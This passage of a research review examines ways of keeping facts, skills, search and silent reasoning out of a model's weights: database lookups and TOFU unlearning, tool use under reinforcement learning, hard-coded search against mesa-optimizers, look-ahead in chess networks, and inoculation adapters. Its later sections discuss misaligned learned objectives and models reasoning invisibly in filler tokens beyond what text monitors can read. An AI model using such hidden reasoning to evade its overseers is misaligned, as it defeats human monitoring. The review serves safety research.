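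Replacing some of the retrieved text with paraphrases of the input cut the training needed by about 40%. The experiment did not test which facts the weights held, and it began with a model that had already learned many. If a model trained from scratch is equally slow to start using its resource, it will learn facts unaided in the meantime. An LMLM probably starts sooner, because the exact words it needs appear immediately before it has to produce them. Developers could shorten the delay further by teaching the model to copy replies about invented people before showing it any real facts, though none of these groups tried this.

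### Deleting facts from the database

A developer can remove a fact from the system by deleting its database entry. Both groups tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. In these tests, the system had to forget ten of the authors (5%) and was then compared with a model that had never trained on those ten.

Zhao and colleagues taught a pretrained model, Llama 3.2 1B, to use lookups by training it on annotated Wikipedia text. They then fine-tuned it on the annotated facts about all 200 authors, with the replies masked. To make it forget ten authors, they deleted those authors' entries from the database without changing the weights. A statistical test could not distinguish the result from the model that had never trained on the ten authors (the benchmark's standard is a p-value above 0.05), and the system still answered other questions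 as well as before. The strongest unlearning method in the comparison, which trains a model away from the unwanted answers, damaged the model's other knowledge. Feldman and colleagues got the same result with Co-LMLM.

This result is evidence about the weights as well as the database. The models had trained on text about the ten authors, yet once the entries were removed they behaved much like models that had not. An ordinary model fine-tuned on the same questions would have retained many of the answers. In this setting, masking left too little information in the weights for the test to detect.

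But TOFU avoids the main difficulty, which is masking every mention of a fact in the pretraining text. Its authors are invented, and nobody outside the benchmark has written about them, so there are no other mentions to mask. Zhao and colleagues also used GPT-4o to annotate the whole TOFU dataset, whereas they had to rely on a smaller model for their Wikipedia text, and they assumed that the database contained every fact in TOFU. A real author would appear in interviews, reviews and other people's biographies, and the annotator would miss some of those mentions.

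Facts about real people are also harder to delete. Co-LMLM saves an entry for every annotated mention, so a database built from web pages could hold the same fact hundreds of times in different words. Each entry records its source document, so a developer can easily remove everything that came from one document. Removing everything about a person is harder, because the developer has to find every entry that mentions them or reveals something about them, including entries about their relatives and colleagues.

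A p-value above 0.05 also means only that the test found no clear difference, and a test of 200 questions about ten authors could miss a small one. An LMLM's normal response to a failed lookup may also hide some knowledge, because the word "unknown" could make the model less likely to give an answer it has memorised. Someone with a copy of the weights could leave that word out. Co-LMLM doesn't have this safeguard. When a search fails, the model goes on writing from its weights, so any fact it has memorised can come out in normal use.

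Neither group trained its model further to see how quickly the deleted facts would return. Anyone who saved the database before the deletion can restore all the facts at once, without training, by putting the old entries back.

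## Supplying skills through tools during reinforcement learning

A database can supply a stored fact, such as Napoleon's date of birth. A skill such as arithmetic, or reading small print in a photograph, applies to new material each time, so a tool has to do the work on request. Models usually learn to use tools through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model writes its own answers and a program rewards the good ones. This process doesn't specify how the model should reach an answer, so the model can improve by using the tool, developing the skill itself, or both.

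### The training loop

A tool call works much like an LMLM's database lookup. Lambert's *Tool Use & Function Calling* describes a setup in which the prompt lists the available tools and the model writes a call between special markers, for instance a few lines of code that compute the 50th Fibonacci number. A program runs the code and inserts the output into the text.

When the model has given its final answer, another program compares it with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Several of the studies below use a method called GRPO, in which the model attempts each question several times, often eight. An attempt i with reward r_i receives an advantage

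A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing.

Developers normally mask the tool's output from the loss, for the same reason that LMLM masks its database replies. Masking also improves ordinary performance. *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) reports a 25% drop in performance in earlier systems that omitted it.

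### Why the reward still favours the skill

Masking doesn't stop the model from learning the skill in other ways, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the model calls the tool in a share c of its attempts. It is right with probability q when it calls the tool and with probability s when it works unaided. Its average reward is

J = c · q + (1 − c) · s

With c fixed, a small improvement in unaided skill raises the average reward at the rate

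dJ/ds = (1 − c) + c · dq/ds

The first term comes from attempts in which the model doesn't use the tool. If it calls the tool 60% of the time, better unaided skill still raises the reward in the other 40%. The second term comes from attempts in which the skill helps the model use the tool. To enlarge the right part of a photograph, for example, a model must already see roughly where to look. The reward therefore stops reinforcing the skill only if the model calls the tool every time and the skill makes no difference to the result.

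A good tool can bring the model closer to that point. The average reward rises with c at the rate q − s, so training makes calls more frequent if the tool does better than the model alone. If the tool also makes every attempt succeed, all the advantages are zero and learning stops. Even then, the reward does not push the model to lose a skill it already has, although the skill may decay as training changes the weights for other reasons.

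### The crop-and-zoom experiments

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested whether models develop a skill while they have a tool that helps with it. They trained two vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on about 15,000 questions, mostly about details in high-resolution pictures. The models could select a rectangle in the picture and get an enlarged view of it. Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion weights) had not been trained with this tool before, but the newer Qwen3-VL (8 billion) had. The reward depended only on the final answer.

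Ma and colleagues tested the models on six benchmarks throughout training, with and without the tool. They split the change in accuracy since the start into two parts:

f_w(t) = f_wo(t) + Δ_tool(t)

Here f_w is the change in performance with the tool available, f_wo is the change without it, and Δ_tool is the change in the gap between performance with and without the tool. They then added up the size of each part over the whole run, ignoring its sign. The tool's share of the total was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, so most of the change was in what the models could do unaided. These shares count declines as well as improvements, and the 0.22 for Qwen3-VL measures a decline in the tool's advantage during training.

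Their control experiment is more informative for withholding. They repeated the training without the tool and compared the models' tool-free accuracy:

| Model | Trained with the tool | Trained without it | Average gap during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.636 | 0.644 | 0.0175 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.681 | 0.678 | 0.0191 |

The models trained without the tool serve as ordinary models here. A separate comparison in the paper gives tool-free scores of 0.484 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.530 for Qwen3-VL, apparently from before the training. With those scores as the floor, the retained share is (0.636 − 0.484) / (0.644 − 0.484), or 95%, for Qwen2.5-VL and 102% for Qwen3-VL, so the tool kept almost none of the improvement out of the weights.

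The errors that remained in Qwen2.5-VL help explain why. On three of the benchmarks, it got 370 questions wrong both before and after training, even with the tool available. It never called the tool on 271 of them, and when Ma and colleagues examined 100 of these, they judged that it should have done so in 82. It called the tool on the other 99 questions, but enlarged the wrong area in 52 and misread a suitable enlargement in 37. The model therefore still had to rely on its own visual perception, whether or not it used the tool.

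A developer could try to make the model call the tool more often. When Ma and colleagues added a 0.1 bonus for correct answers that used the tool, Qwen2.5-VL made more useful calls but also more harmful ones. The study covers only one tool and two generations of one model family, so a tool that needs less skill to operate might keep more of the ability out of the model.

### Whether the model absorbs what the tool does

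In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a vision-language model from the same starting point, one with tools and one without, and ran each version four times. The tools' advantage (accuracy with them minus accuracy without them) peaked at 0.064 at step 125 and later fell to 0.036. Task scores kept rising after that peak, so Cui and colleagues infer that tool-free accuracy was catching up and that the model had absorbed part of what the tools contributed.

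If accuracy with tools rose and the gap between accuracy with and without tools narrowed, tool-free accuracy must have risen. This doesn't show that the model learned anything from the tools, because tool-free accuracy rose just as much in the crop-and-zoom control, where models had no tool.

A second measurement addresses this problem. Cui and colleagues took questions that the model had failed alone but answered correctly when shown a tool's output. They then measured the share of these that the tool-trained model could solve without tools and the model trained without tools could not. It peaked at about 19% near step 163 and ended at 14%. This is better evidence, but it leaves out questions that only the model trained without tools could solve. Part of the 14% may also be chance, since two runs of identical training would differ on some questions.

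### Information that the model never receives

Some questions are impossible without the tool, however long the model trains. A vision-language model shrinks a large picture before processing it, which can erase a distant street sign, while the tool works on the original. Cui and colleagues devised a test for this. They shrank each picture as the model would, enlarged it again, and ran the tool on the degraded copy:

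recoverable if answer(T(U(Φ_B(I)), c)) = y*

In this formula, I is the original picture, Φ_B shrinks it to a budget of B pixels, U enlarges the result, T is the tool with instructions c, and y* is the correct answer. If the tool's output from this degraded copy still leads the model to the correct answer, the necessary detail survived in the model's input, and the tool supplies only computation. If it doesn't, the tool probably supplies information missing from the model's input, although a better tool might have extracted the detail from the degraded copy.

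The 19% and 14% above are for questions that passed this test. For those that failed, the share stayed at about 2%. The threshold for passing was close to the size of one patch, the small square of pixels that the model processes as a unit. When Cui and colleagues increased the resolution of the pictures for the failed questions, the model learned to answer them almost as readily as those that passed.

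Missing information is the strongest barrier in any of these experiments, because no change to the weights can restore a detail that isn't in the input. But a user can easily get around this barrier by cropping the photograph before uploading it. The barrier also applies only to information that differs from case to case. A question about Napoleon's birth date doesn't contain the date, but the weights can store it because it never changes.

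### Teaching the skill on purpose

Cui and colleagues wanted the model to work without tools, so their method deliberately trains the skills that tools supply into it, which a developer withholding a skill has to avoid. They begin with worked examples of questions that a tool's output helped the model solve, and train the model to predict the output as well as use it. They give the loss on the output tokens, which masking would normally remove, a weight of 0.1.

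Reinforcement learning follows, with the tools gradually withdrawn, which is called annealing. The probability that a call reaches the real tool falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 500 of 600 steps. When a call doesn't go through, the model has to write the output it expects and continue from that. The program still runs the tool out of the model's sight and calculates the reward as

R = R_answer + 0.5 · R_observation

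where R_observation measures how closely the model's guess matches the real output. The program also uses distillation. Much as in the company-memo experiment described earlier, the model with the real output acts as a teacher for the same model without it.

With this method, the share of recoverable questions that the model learned to solve rose to 42%. With no tools running, it averaged 74.3 on eleven benchmarks, compared with 70.8 for the model trained without tools. The share fell to 18% when Cui and colleagues left out the early training on tool outputs, and to 27% when they cut off the tools abruptly at step 250 instead of withdrawing them gradually.

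A developer withholding a skill should therefore mask the tool's output, give no reward for predicting it, and keep the tool running throughout training, because outages, like failed database lookups, give the model practice at working without the tool. Discarding the attempts in which the tool failed would remove that practice, though none of these studies tried it.

### Reports of dependence

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) describe models that rely heavily on tools. They tested a range of models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They called a problem simple for a model if the model solved it in at least four of eight attempts without tools. Then they made tools available and counted how often the models called them.

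On simple problems, four models trained to use tools through reinforcement learning averaged 1.42 tool calls per problem, compared with 0.86 for six general-purpose open models. One of the four averaged 3.09 calls and another 0.21. Access to the tools lowered the four models' average accuracy on these problems from 93.2% to 89.9%. In another test, on a mixed set of problems, the general-purpose model Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on the problems it solved more than 90% of the time without tools.

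Zeng and colleagues blame this partly on rewards that depend only on the final answer, because such rewards don't penalize needless calls. When they also rewarded models for using fewer calls, unnecessary calls fell by 66.7% in a model with 7 billion weights and by 60.7% in one with 32 billion, without loss of accuracy.

These results show models calling tools for problems they could already solve. They don't show that a model's ability collapses when its tool is removed, though the paper is sometimes cited as evidence of that. They also don't show that training left the models' unaided skill intact. A simple problem is by definition one that the model can solve alone, so a model that lost skill would have fewer simple problems but still score high on the remaining ones.

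*AutoTIR* (2025) reports that prohibiting tools sharply reduced its system's scores on every benchmark, especially in mathematics and on questions that require a lot of knowledge. Like the fall in LMLM's score when its database was disconnected, this drop shows only how much the complete system relies on its tools. Testing whether the model had lost a skill would require comparing it with its earlier version.

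Kumar and colleagues made that comparison. They trained models on about 170,000 questions, giving them a search engine for some and Python for the GSM8K problems, then tested them on GSM8K without tools. The scores barely changed, going from 91.6 to 91.4 for the model with 7 billion weights and from 85.3 to 85.6 for the model with 3 billion.

The training method may have helped to preserve the skill. A second network estimates the probability V that the model will eventually answer correctly, before and after each step. The credit for a step is the difference:

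A = V(after) − V(before)

If the model can already answer a question, V is high from the start, so an unnecessary tool call earns almost no credit. The trained model used tools 38.6% of the time on search questions that the original 7-billion-weight model could sometimes answer alone, compared with 82.6% for a model trained with Search-R1, an earlier method. A model that uses tools that often might keep less of its unaided skill, but the GSM8K comparison did not include one.

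### Explaining the different results

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the models could do before they had the tool. Kumar and colleagues' larger model failed all five unaided attempts on only 3% of the GSM8K problems, and the smaller one on 8%. Both models already had the skill when they got the tool, so the unchanged scores show only that they kept it. The crop-and-zoom models had more to learn, and they learned it despite the tool. All these experiments started from pretrained models, so none shows whether supplying a calculator from the beginning would keep arithmetic out of the weights. To do that, a developer would also have to control pretraining, as Zhao and colleagues did for facts.

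The results also depend on whether the task is possible without the tool. If a sign is too small to be legible in the model's input, the model could never have read it without the tool, so training did not cause that dependence. Benchmarks that mix such questions with ones the model could answer from its input alone can make training seem to cause more dependence than it does.

If each tool call reduces the reward by k, calling is worthwhile only when q − k is greater than s. Without this penalty, calling is worthwhile even when the tool is only slightly better than the model, so the model calls more often and practises less. A penalty should make it practise more, but practice doesn't guarantee learning. When Cui and colleagues penalised calls instead of withdrawing the tools, the share of recoverable questions learned was 13%, about the same as with ordinary tool training. A developer withholding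 a skill still has good reason not to penalise calls, since a penalty encourages the model to try without the tool.

### Skills that a model has but doesn't use

A model can fail without its tool because it never learned the skill or because it has stopped using it. Ma and colleagues demonstrated the second case by describing the zoom tool in the prompt but blocking its use. Accuracy fell from 48.4% to 42.6% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 53.0% to 40.0% in Qwen3-VL, then recovered when they removed the description, with no change to the weights. Testing a model with the tool switched off but still described in the prompt can therefore make the model look less capable than it is.

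Models can also fall back on their own knowledge when a tool fails. Kumar and colleagues forced their larger model to use a search tool on 200 questions that the original model could sometimes answer without it. The larger model answered 85.5% correctly when the search worked, 83.0% when the tool returned an empty reply, and 78.0% when it returned garbled text.

If a model has only stopped using a skill, the protection is weak. An ordinary user may be able to revive the skill by asking the model to work without tools, and someone who holds the weights could probably restore it with little training, because the model already knows how to do the task. If the model never learned the skill, both would need to do more work to get it, though an agent that can run code may build the missing tool itself.

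These experiments don't show that supplying a tool during reinforcement learning can keep a model from learning a skill. This is most likely to work if the model starts without the skill, calls a reliable tool every time, and needs none of the skill to operate it, but these conditions are hard to meet. A calculator comes closer to meeting them than a zoom tool, because a model needs little arithmetic to copy two numbers into a call but has to see an image fairly well to choose where to zoom. Even with a calculator, the model has to decide what to calculate, and reinforcement learning will keep improving that part of its mathematics.

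## Supplying search and working memory from outside

A search program tries possible moves or plans and keeps the ones that score best, so it can take over some of the decisions that a calculator leaves to the model. In 2019, a concern about goals led to the suggestion that developers might build such a program into a system so that the trained network has less need to search for itself.

### Why avoid learned search

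*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Developers write some optimizers, such as chess engines, by hand. Training could also produce one if searching turned out to be a good way to lower the loss. The paper calls a trained network of this kind a mesa-optimizer.

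The danger is in the objective that such a network would use to guide its search. Developers choose the loss but not the network's internal objective, and different objectives can do equally well on the training examples. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to look for doors, or for red things. If it learned to look for red things, it would plan a competent route to the wrong place in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. In the worst case that Hubinger and colleagues describe, a capable system behaves as if it had the intended objective without having it. They did not think the systems of 2019 were dangerous in this way.

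In their one-paragraph proposal, the developer hard-codes the search, for example as Monte Carlo tree search (which explores a game's possible continuations, following the more promising moves further), and the network supplies only the objective. The more searching the hard-coded program does, the less the network should gain by learning to search.

When the argument was posted online, a reader objected that the risk comes from a wrong objective, and the network would still be learning the objective. One reply was that hard-coding search might prevent mesa-optimization altogether, and was not meant to improve a mesa-optimizer's goals. Another was that a programmer can more easily inspect and adjust an objective that the network passes to a separate search program than one encoded in its weights, though the objective could still be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. The proposal therefore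 addresses only part of the concern, and only if supplying search from outside discourages the network from learning its own.

### Testing the argument with its own model

Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of when training favours learned search, which they apply to varied environments but not to the hard-coding proposal. It measures search in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Training has P bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing a different response. The network itself can search by x bits in each situation, and training must spend f(x) bits to produce a network that can do so. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning the network's responses, divided among the N situations. Training is assumed to choose the x that maximises

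(P − f(x)) / N + x

As N grows, tuning spreads more thinly, while a general search procedure works everywhere, so learned search becomes more attractive.

The following extension to outside search is not in the paper, and its numbers are invented. Let P = 100, N = 10 and f(x) = x². A network that does no searching gets 10 bits per situation from tuning alone. The best choice is x = 5, which gives 7.5 + 5 = 12.5 bits. In a more uniform environment with N = 4, the best x is only 2.

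Now add an outside program that contributes h bits in every situation:

(P − x²) / N + x + h

The best x is still 5 for any value of h, because the program raises the total by the same amount for every x. If outside search only adds to what the network does, it does not push training toward less internal search.

The proposal can still work if the task has a required level of performance and gives no credit for exceeding it. Suppose 12 bits are enough. Without help, the network needs an x of at least 2.8. With 4 bits of outside search, a network with no search of its own reaches 14 bits, so training does not push it to learn any.

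It can also work if search has diminishing returns. Suppose that y bits of search, inside and outside together, are worth only y − y²/40, so that the first bits help most and nothing is gained beyond 20. Training then maximises

(P − x²) / N + (x + h) − (x + h)² / 40

and the best x is (20 − h)/5, for h up to 20.

| Outside search, h | Best x if the bits simply add | Least x that reaches 12 bits | Best x with diminishing returns |
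|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

If search itself has diminishing returns, five bits of outside search displace only one bit of internal search, and the internal search disappears only when further search has no benefit. If only the reward flattens as the total rises, x = 5 still gets the highest reward, though the push towards it is weaker.

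Which case applies depends on the task. If a puzzle has one right answer, a strong enough search program can solve it without the network's help. In self-play, there is no fixed level of play to reach, because the opponent improves too. Training on games also rewards the network for looking ahead, even when the outside search is good. The search has to stop at some position and use the network to evaluate it, and a network that can look two moves further will evaluate it better.

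### Look-ahead inside Leela Chess Zero

In the discussion of the 2019 post, one of its authors suspected that the network inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, already did some searching. A reader replied that a larger network might manage with rules of thumb alone. Researchers later tested a similar network from Leela Chess Zero, an open chess engine based on AlphaZero's design. Leela uses Monte Carlo tree search both to generate its training games and to play. Its policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position, and the search uses these probabilities to decide which moves to explore first.

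Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network without the search program. It has 109 million weights and still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't, since rules of thumb are least likely to be enough there. In each puzzle the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again. The researchers looked for signs that the network uses the player's second move in choosing the first.

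In one method, activation patching, the researchers ran the network on a slightly altered board, copied its internal values for one square into a run on the original board, and measured how much the probability of the right move fell. The network keeps separate internal values for each of the 64 squares, so they could test the squares one at a time. About two-thirds of the way through the network, replacing the values for the square where the player's later move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. Among squares unconnected with the change to the board or the player's two moves, the largest effect was equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

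They then traced how this information travels. Attention heads are the parts of the network that pass information between squares, and one head often passed it from the later move's square back to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to below 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. Other heads connect squares according to how a particular piece moves, and seem to compute what that piece could do after the later move.

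Finally, they trained a probe, a small predictor that reads a network's internal values. It correctly predicted the square of the later move in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% when trained on a copy of the network with random weights. A probe alone could pick up information that the network never uses, but together with the patching results it is convincing evidence of look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, which is what people usually mean by search.

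Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for that comparison in 609 positions where two first moves were about equally good. Disrupting the square of the later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as expected if it compares the two. In longer puzzles, Cruz found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves, though the seventh was faint and seemed close to the limit. The results varied greatly with the pattern of captures and whether checkmate was near, and Cruz concedes that sophisticated pattern matching could still explain them.

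Even when the network has looked ahead correctly, it doesn't always use the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) checked which move the network favored after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, a middle layer favored the right move but the network finally output a different one. Signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles, and a probe could identify the player's later move with up to 79% accuracy. Most of the puzzles required a sacrifice, which the last layers tended to replace with a quieter move. When the researchers adjusted internal values near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same adjustment raised the score from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 newly missed.

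Testing the network's moves would overstate how well planning had been withheld. The test would count those 8,648 puzzles as ones the network can't solve, although it already computes the answers, and someone with the weights could recover most of those answers without further training.

### Search as help and as target

It is tempting to conclude that outside search failed to keep look-ahead out of Leela, but Leela's training doesn't test that. The search program counts how often it visits each possible move, and training makes the policy network match those counts:

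L = −Σ_a v_a · log p_a

Here v_a is the share of visits that went to move a, and p_a is the probability the network gave that move before any search. The version Jenner and colleagues studied learned this way from the searches of an earlier model.

Search helps Leela win games, but the policy network has to lower this loss without it, by predicting the search's result. Looking ahead is a good way to do that. This is distillation, so Leela's look-ahead is expected. We can infer little from it about a network that receives the search's help before the loss is calculated, as the 2019 argument requires. Monte Carlo tree search was the paper's own example, so a developer who used it in the usual AlphaZero form could end up teaching the network to look ahead.

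The chess network that Google DeepMind trained on Stockfish's annotations has the same problem, because Stockfish is a search program. Jenner and colleagues did not examine the network, but they think it may have learned internal look-ahead because it resembles Leela in design and strength.

Sokoban offers a cleaner comparison. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid and can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from rewards over 250 million moves. The agent had no search program, no built-in model of the game's rules and no search results to copy.

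A probe with only 160 weights learned to predict, from the agent's internal values for a square, which direction, if any, the agent would next push a box off it. It did far better than a probe that read the board directly. Mapped across the grid, its predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and the agent replaced a route when it turned out to be blocked. Editing the internal values changed the plan, and the agent's behaviour changed to match. The plans appeared at the same stage of training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra thinking time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) analysed the planning mechanism in the weights of a network of the same design, and its findings held in four other independently trained networks.

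Reward alone can therefore produce planning, without a search program to imitate. The agent's design probably helped, because the agent processes each position several times and carries information from one move to the next. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that this kind of memory would favour learned search.

| Network | Does outside search help it lower the loss? | Is it trained to match a search? | Planning inside |
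|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's policy network | No | Yes | Look-ahead found |
| DeepMind's chess network | No | Yes | Not examined in these studies |
| Sokoban agents | No | No | Found |
| The arrangement in the 2019 proposal | Yes | No | Not examined in these studies |

Filling in the last row would take an experiment with three networks of the same design, starting from random weights and playing the same game. The first would learn from the results of its games with no search program. The second would also learn only from results, but a search program would choose its moves using the network's evaluations. The third would learn to match a search program's choices. The researchers would then disconnect the search and compare how well each network plays alone and how much look-ahead they can detect in it with patching and probes.

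If the 2019 argument is right, the network trained with search attached should show less look-ahead than the one trained without it. If Leela's look-ahead comes mainly from its training targets, the network trained to match a search should show the most. Repeating the experiment with stronger and weaker search programs, and with fixed-strength opponents as well as self-play, would show whether the network does less internal search only when the outside program can do the needed search well enough on its own.

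Even a clear result would leave open whether a network has its own objective. The 2019 worry was about networks that search in pursuit of such an objective. Studies of look-ahead in chess and route-finding in Sokoban show that networks can learn to search, but none identified a separate objective that the search serves.

### Written reasoning as outside memory

A language model can also search in writing. It passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can complete before it has to write something. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read the result back and continue from it. This written reasoning, called chain of thought, serves as working memory outside the weights. Developers value it partly because people and monitoring programs can read it, which is useful only as long as the model can't do the same reasoning silently. Here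 the written steps are the outside resource, and silent reasoning is the ability being withheld.

The analogy with a search program is imperfect because a search program is supposed to do the searching instead of the model, whereas written steps let the model do more searching than it could do internally. This may make the complete system a better planner, and a more dangerous one if its goals are wrong. The benefit is that others can see the planning.

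Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how far ahead models can plan without writing anything in *The Depth Ceiling*. The model receives a list of connections that form several equally long branches from a central point, and has to name the first step towards a target at the end of one branch. Nothing near the centre shows which branch is right, so the model has to follow the whole branch. They trained each model on branches of a single length and gave it only the correct answer.

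A tiny transformer trained from scratch learned to plan three steps ahead. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could only prompt with examples, reached seven with its reasoning switched off. These figures are generous, since a model passed a given length if it did detectably better than chance with at least one number of branches. Models taught to write out the steps solved twenty-step problems, the longest tried, after only 20 training updates.

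Other tests gave similar results. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models as large as Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, had to look up values and combine each one with a running result. When they had to answer directly, they could not complete more than about six steps. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models had to follow one link in a text and then find the birth year it led to. Guessing would score 33.3%. Models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of other text removed most of their advantage over guessing. Every smaller model scored within five percentage points of guessing.

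Models are also unreliable at combining facts stored in their weights. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on invented facts failed to combine two of them without writing out their reasoning, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), models combine facts reliably when the second step falls within what they were trained on, and fail otherwise, even when they have learned both facts. This gives a developer who withholds facts a little protection against a model reconstructing them from related ones, but the protection disappears once the model can write out its reasoning.

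### Has silent reasoning grown anyway?

Silent reasoning seems to have improved in models whose training let them write out their steps. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested Kimi K2 and the later Kimi K2.5, which had been through reinforcement learning with written reasoning. Both had to answer immediately. On sums of two remembered facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, Kimi K2 scored 27% and Kimi K2.5 scored 39%. On small systems of equations, they scored 18% and 31%.

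The cause of these gains is unclear, because Kimi K2.5 is a newer model that differs in other ways, and the two models' tests were not run under identical conditions. The same problem applies to the increase from GPT-4o's five to GPT-5.4's seven. The scores do show that having written steps available during training does not completely prevent silent reasoning from improving.

The large gap between silent and written reasoning is also poor evidence that the written steps hold silent reasoning back. The tiny transformer in the branching task never wrote any steps, yet its limit was the lowest of all. A better explanation is that training on the correct answer alone provides too little feedback. A model gets no credit for following a branch halfway, so it has to find the whole procedure at once. Models trained on five-step problems could later solve some with eight steps, though models trained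 on eight-step problems learned nothing. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small models trained on short and long problems together learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead without writing.

The current limit is therefore fragile. A developer who wants a model to keep reasoning in writing should avoid training it to answer directly on problems that gradually get harder or distilling written solutions into immediate answers, because either could quickly teach the model to reason silently.

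Extra text can also help a model even when it contains no readable reasoning. When Brauer and colleagues put meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer, DeepSeek V3's score on the systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%. The model used the extra positions for calculations that a reader of the text could not see. The researchers could recover many of the intermediate values from the model's internal state, so a monitor with access to the weights might still follow the calculations. A developer who relies on the text alone would have to limit filler as well as direct answers.

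To test whether written steps suppress silent reasoning, researchers could repeat the control from the crop-and-zoom experiments. They would train two copies of a model on the same problems, let only one write out its steps, and then test both without writing. If the copy trained to work silently improved much more, the written steps would be keeping some of the ability out of the weights. If both improved about equally, as the vision models did, the steps would be making the system more capable without stopping the model from learning to reason silently.

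## Supplying an ability from a removable part of the model

Instead of a search program or a written chain of thought, developers can supply the ability with extra weights that they attach to the model for training and remove before release. In one procedure, they train a small part to show the unwanted behaviour, freeze it, and then train the rest of the model with that part attached. In another, they train all the parts together but use labels on the training text to direct what the model learns about a sensitive subject into a removable part.

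### An adapter that already has the unwanted trait

Fine-tuning data often teach a model something useful and something harmful at once. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on replies in French that gave dangerous advice about extreme sports. They wanted the model to learn to answer in French, but training on one kind of harmful advice can make a model give harmful answers on many other subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

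Their resource is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model and detach again. Where a layer of the network would turn its input x into Wx, the adapter changes the result to

Wx + BAx

The matrices A and B together contain far fewer weights than W, so training them takes little compute. Removing them restores the original layer exactly.

Riché and colleagues had another model rewrite 5,000 replies from a general chat dataset to make them flagrantly misaligned, and trained an adapter on the rewritten replies. They then attached this adapter to the model, froze it, and trained a second adapter on the French sports advice. Finally, they removed the first adapter and kept the second. With the first adapter attached, the model already tended to give harmful answers, so the second adapter had less to learn from the harmful side of the data. In most of the paper's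 nine setups, the loss at the start of the second adapter's training was lower with the first adapter attached, as expected under this explanation.

They measured success by comparing how strongly three models showed the unwanted trait, written u:

suppression = (u_ordinary − u_method) / (u_ordinary − u_before)

Here u_ordinary is for a model fine-tuned on the same data without protection, u_method is for the protected model, and u_before is for the model before fine-tuning. Suppression is therefore one minus the share of the ordinary increase over u_before that remains in the protected model. Adapters trained on unrelated text scored about as well as adapters trained on the same questions as the task data, so a developer could make one adapter for a trait and reuse it.

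Control experiments support the explanation. A frozen adapter of random weights, scaled to the same size, gave almost no protection in any setup. An adapter trained on a different trait gave some protection, but clearly less than an adapter trained on the right trait.

The protection has a price, because the model also learned less of what the researchers wanted it to learn. To reduce this loss, they tried a gated version in which the adapter contributes

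B(g(x) ⊙ Ax)

where g(x) is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, calculated from the input, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gate trains during the second stage and learns when to turn the frozen adapter down. The model then kept more of the wanted trait but also picked up more of the unwanted one. Results varied greatly from setup to setup, and the averages have wide margins of error, so it is unclear how much better adapters are than the simpler methods described below.

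### Security vectors

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, had already used a frozen adapter in this way, under the name "security vectors". They trained it on 100 harmful exchanges, attached it to Llama 2 7B Chat, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, and then trained the model's own weights on 1,000 other harmful exchanges. When they did this training without the adapter, the model gave replies with the highest harmfulness rating to 55% of harmful test requests. When they attached the adapter during training and removed it afterwards, the model gave such replies to 0% of them. The model could still learn other things, including details about 100 invented people that were mixed in with the harmful examples.

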